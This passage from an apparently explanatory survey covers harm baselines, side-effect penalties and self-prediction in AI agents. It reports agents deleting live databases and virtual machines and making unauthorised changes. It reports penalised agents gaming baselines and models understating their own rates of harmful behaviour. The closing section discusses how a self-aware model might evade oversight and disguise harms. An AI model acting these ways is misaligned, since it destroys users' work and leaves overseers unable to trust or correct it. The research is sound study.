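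Beckers and colleagues also criticise "no treatment" as a default, because under it a hospital that treats nobody does no harm. They argue that this would make turning patients away preferable to using the risky drug. Under the scoring rule above, no treatment scores 0.5 and the risky drug scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so this is true only if λ is greater than 3. If it is, and no other drug is available, the rule would favour no treatment and more patients would die, as under the harm-weighting rule in the first section.

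Whether someone judges an action harmful can also depend on which alternatives they consider. In another of Beckers and colleagues' examples, a self-driving car steers into a safety fence to avoid a stationary car, and the driver, Bob, is injured. Carrying straight on would have injured him more badly. But Bob says the car could have alerted him, and he would have steered around the obstacle. A model that compared only the manufacturer's two options, steering into the fence or carrying straight on, could reason correctly about both and still miss the alternative that matters to Bob, which is alerting him.

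### What counts as a side effect?

Researchers have to choose a baseline too when they want an agent to avoid damage that nobody thought to forbid. If a robot's only goal is to cross a room quickly, it has no reason to walk around a vase that is in the way. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent a reason by subtracting a penalty at each step:

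total reward = task reward − β × (distance between the current state and a baseline state).

The number β sets how much side effects matter. In one simple grid game, a conveyor belt carries a vase that will break if it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off. The table shows what three baselines would penalise in a game like this.

| Baseline | What the agent loses points for | Possible bad result |
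|---|---|---|
| The starting state | Any difference from how things began | It prevents changes that have nothing to do with it |
| Never acting | Any difference from a world without the agent | It saves the vase, then puts it back to break |
| Not acting at this step | Any difference made by its latest action | It ignores damage that stopping would also cause |

Penalizing changes from the starting state works well for the vase, which was intact at the start. But if the belt is carrying sushi to a hungry customer, the agent can avoid a penalty by taking the dish away before the customer eats it. In the tests, agents with some versions of the penalty did this.

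If the baseline is what would happen if the agent never acted, the vase would break by the end of the game, so a saved vase counts as a side effect. With a penalty of 2 points per step, an agent that saves the vase with 18 steps left would lose 36 points by leaving it safe. The agent can keep the 50-point reward and avoid most of the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt.

With the third baseline, the agent compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. It is penalized at most once for moving the vase, and not for leaving it alone afterwards. This baseline avoided both bad results in the tests. However, if an agent driving on a winding road did nothing, the car would crash. The agent would therefore get no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. The agent also has to look beyond the next step, because a vase it puts on the belt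 is still intact then and breaks only later.

The choice of distance measure matters too. A measure based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline gives the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues instead average how much harder the agent has made it to reach each possible state. This solved the problem in their tests, but it isn't practical outside small games because it compares every pair of states.

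The agents in these games also had a perfect simulator that showed what would happen if they did nothing. A language-model agent would have to predict this itself, and if its prediction was wrong, it would misjudge which actions to avoid.

### When language-model agents cause damage

Counting the changes that the user didn't authorise is one way to avoid choosing a baseline. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) does this for 201 simulated office tasks. Eleven frontier models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the goal. The rate was highest for ambiguous requests, but it still averaged 8.4% on tasks with other kinds of trap. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) extends the idea to reading, with a test in which looking at something can permanently remove an option that the agent needs later.

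Agents may also damage finished work when someone wrongly says it is faulty. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), this happened in up to 60% of runs. Stronger models often damaged the work after finding evidence that it was correct, so missing information can't be the whole explanation. These tests measure damage, which can come from misreading a request or giving in to pressure as well as from misjudging a consequence.

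Outside such tests, the clearest reported case of a misjudged consequence is from July 2026. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), a report on the Russian site SecurityLab, describes how Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups saved only part of the data. The baseline outcome is easy to determine because the data would still exist if the model had done nothing. The harm is the data that the backups couldn't restore, plus any disruption.

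As reported, the model was mistaken about which database it was using. It may have been able to predict exactly what its action would do to a given database, but it also had to infer which one it was acting on, a hidden fact like the locked door in the section on planning. A separate check of which database was connected might have helped, whereas practice on what-if questions that state every relevant fact wouldn't necessarily have.

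*TheMCPCompany* (2025) reports another irreversible mistake, this one in a research test. GPT-5 deleted a virtual machine while working on tasks in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

The cause is less certain in other cases. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that an agent in the coding tool Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an allegation that Anthropic's Claude Code destroyed a developer's work. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, an agent with access to a production server erased a finished season of a TV show. A deletion doesn't show what the agent expected to happen. The agent could have predicted the loss correctly but misunderstood what the user wanted. An apology doesn't settle this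 either, because a model can write a plausible explanation that has little to do with why it acted.

The same uncertainty applies to larger counts, such as Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, which lists 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. We can't assume that the agent misjudged a consequence in every case. Cyera also sells security products for AI systems, so it benefits if the problem looks serious.

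The individual incidents all involve lost data or resources. In none of them did an agent become harmful because conditions changed, or undo its own good work to avoid a side-effect penalty. The evidence for those dangers is a proof and some small simulations.

### Can a model say what it would do?

Before giving an agent access to a live database, developers may want to know how it would behave there. They can't test every situation, so they might ask the model what it would do if, for example, it couldn't tell whether the database was live. This is an interventional question about the model itself, so developers can check the answer if they can set up the situation.

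In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions like this about very simple behaviour, such as whether the next number they would give in a sequence would be even. On new kinds of prompt, training raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4%. To test whether a model had information about itself that others couldn't learn from examples, the researchers trained a second model to predict the first. Llama 70B was 17 points more accurate at predicting its own behaviour than GPT-4o was at predicting Llama's, although GPT-4o was generally more capable. But the models did poorly at predicting longer outputs, such as stories.

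Later studies have been less encouraging. Two similar models can often predict each other well, so a model may not need special knowledge of itself to predict its own behavior accurately. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) controlled for this similarity and found no such self-knowledge about language. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) borrows a distinction from economics between stated preferences, here the principles a model gives in answer to general questions, and revealed preferences, the choices it makes in concrete situations.

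The most thorough comparison is *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026). It covers nine models, three of which ran both with and without reasoning, making 12 setups in total. Blandfort and Pawar measured how often the model in each setup did things such as giving up a correct answer under pressure, lying or breaking a rule, and then asked it to predict those rates. The table shows the average correlation between predicted and actual rates, where 1 would be perfect and 0 means no relationship.

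| What the models saw | Model's answers about itself | Its answers about AI agents in general | Average of other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

A model's answers about itself predicted its behaviour no better than its answers about AI agents in general. The last column has an advantage because averaging several answers removes some of the noise. But even without averaging, a model's answers fitted its own behaviour only 0.02 better than they fitted other models' behaviour. Frontier models were not noticeably better than smaller ones at predicting their own behaviour.

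The correlation was only 0.04 partly because models often gave nearly constant answers about dropping correct answers and misusing tools. A model that predicts it would never do something, whatever the situation, gets a correlation of zero. When models had to choose which of two situations was more likely to produce the behaviour, the correlation rose to 0.22. Models also predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

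The other models' measured behaviour was a better guide, with a correlation of 0.53. But this requires running those models in the same situations, so it doesn't help when nobody can set the situation up. A developer who can run them can usually run the model in question too. Training a model on records of its own behaviour improved some narrow predictions, but it also changed the behaviour, so the predictions partly described the model's earlier behaviour. Binder and colleagues had found that models' predictions could adjust to such changes, though only on much simpler tasks.

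Other comparisons also found large gaps between how models describe themselves and how they behave. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) turned questionnaire statements into realistic scenarios and found that a model's agreement with a statement poorly predicted what it did in the matching scenario. Some mismatches are reasonable. For example, a model may report that it tends to put other people's views first but refuse to do so when those views are harmful. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that models' self-descriptions barely matched people's ratings of their behaviour. On one trait close to helpfulness, self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with ratings by other language models but only 0.18 with ratings by people. A developer who used a language model to check self-descriptions could therefore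 trust them too much.

The size of the gap also depends on how researchers ask. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that stated preferences matched choices much better when models could say that they had no preference. Models' decisions can also be predicted from the probabilities they give for facts about a case. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), such predictions explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variation in the most capable models' decisions, even in new domains. Developers might therefore learn more by asking a model how likely it is that a database is live than by asking how careful it would be.

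Developers who relied on a model's description of itself could approve it for work in which it would cause damage. These studies show that such descriptions are unreliable, but they don't report any accident caused by trusting one.

### The same ability with bad aims

Better counterfactual reasoning could also help a model do harm if its objective rewards harm. The scoring rule that subtracts λ times the harm does this when λ is negative, and Richens and colleagues call such an agent "harm seeking". If λ is −1, the mild drug scores 0.8 and the risky drug 0.9, so the agent prescribes the risky one. Its patients survive at the same rate as those of an agent that avoids harm, so a hospital that monitored only survival would not notice the problem.

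Binder and colleagues also warn that a model that understands itself well may be better at working out how people are testing it and at evading their oversight. It might also coordinate with copies of itself without communicating. Their training didn't make models better at tasks that involved coordinating with copies, so this was a concern about future models.

A model can choose a damaging action without counterfactual reasoning, because it only needs to predict what the action will do, and any useful planner can do that to some extent. Counterfactual reasoning would help more with concealment, because the model could pick harms that look like losses that would have happened anyway. It would also help the model learn from a failed attempt by working out which step led to its detection. But the people overseeing the model need this ability too. To discover that 10 in 100 patients are dying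 because of the risky drug, they have to work out what would have happened to those patients without it.
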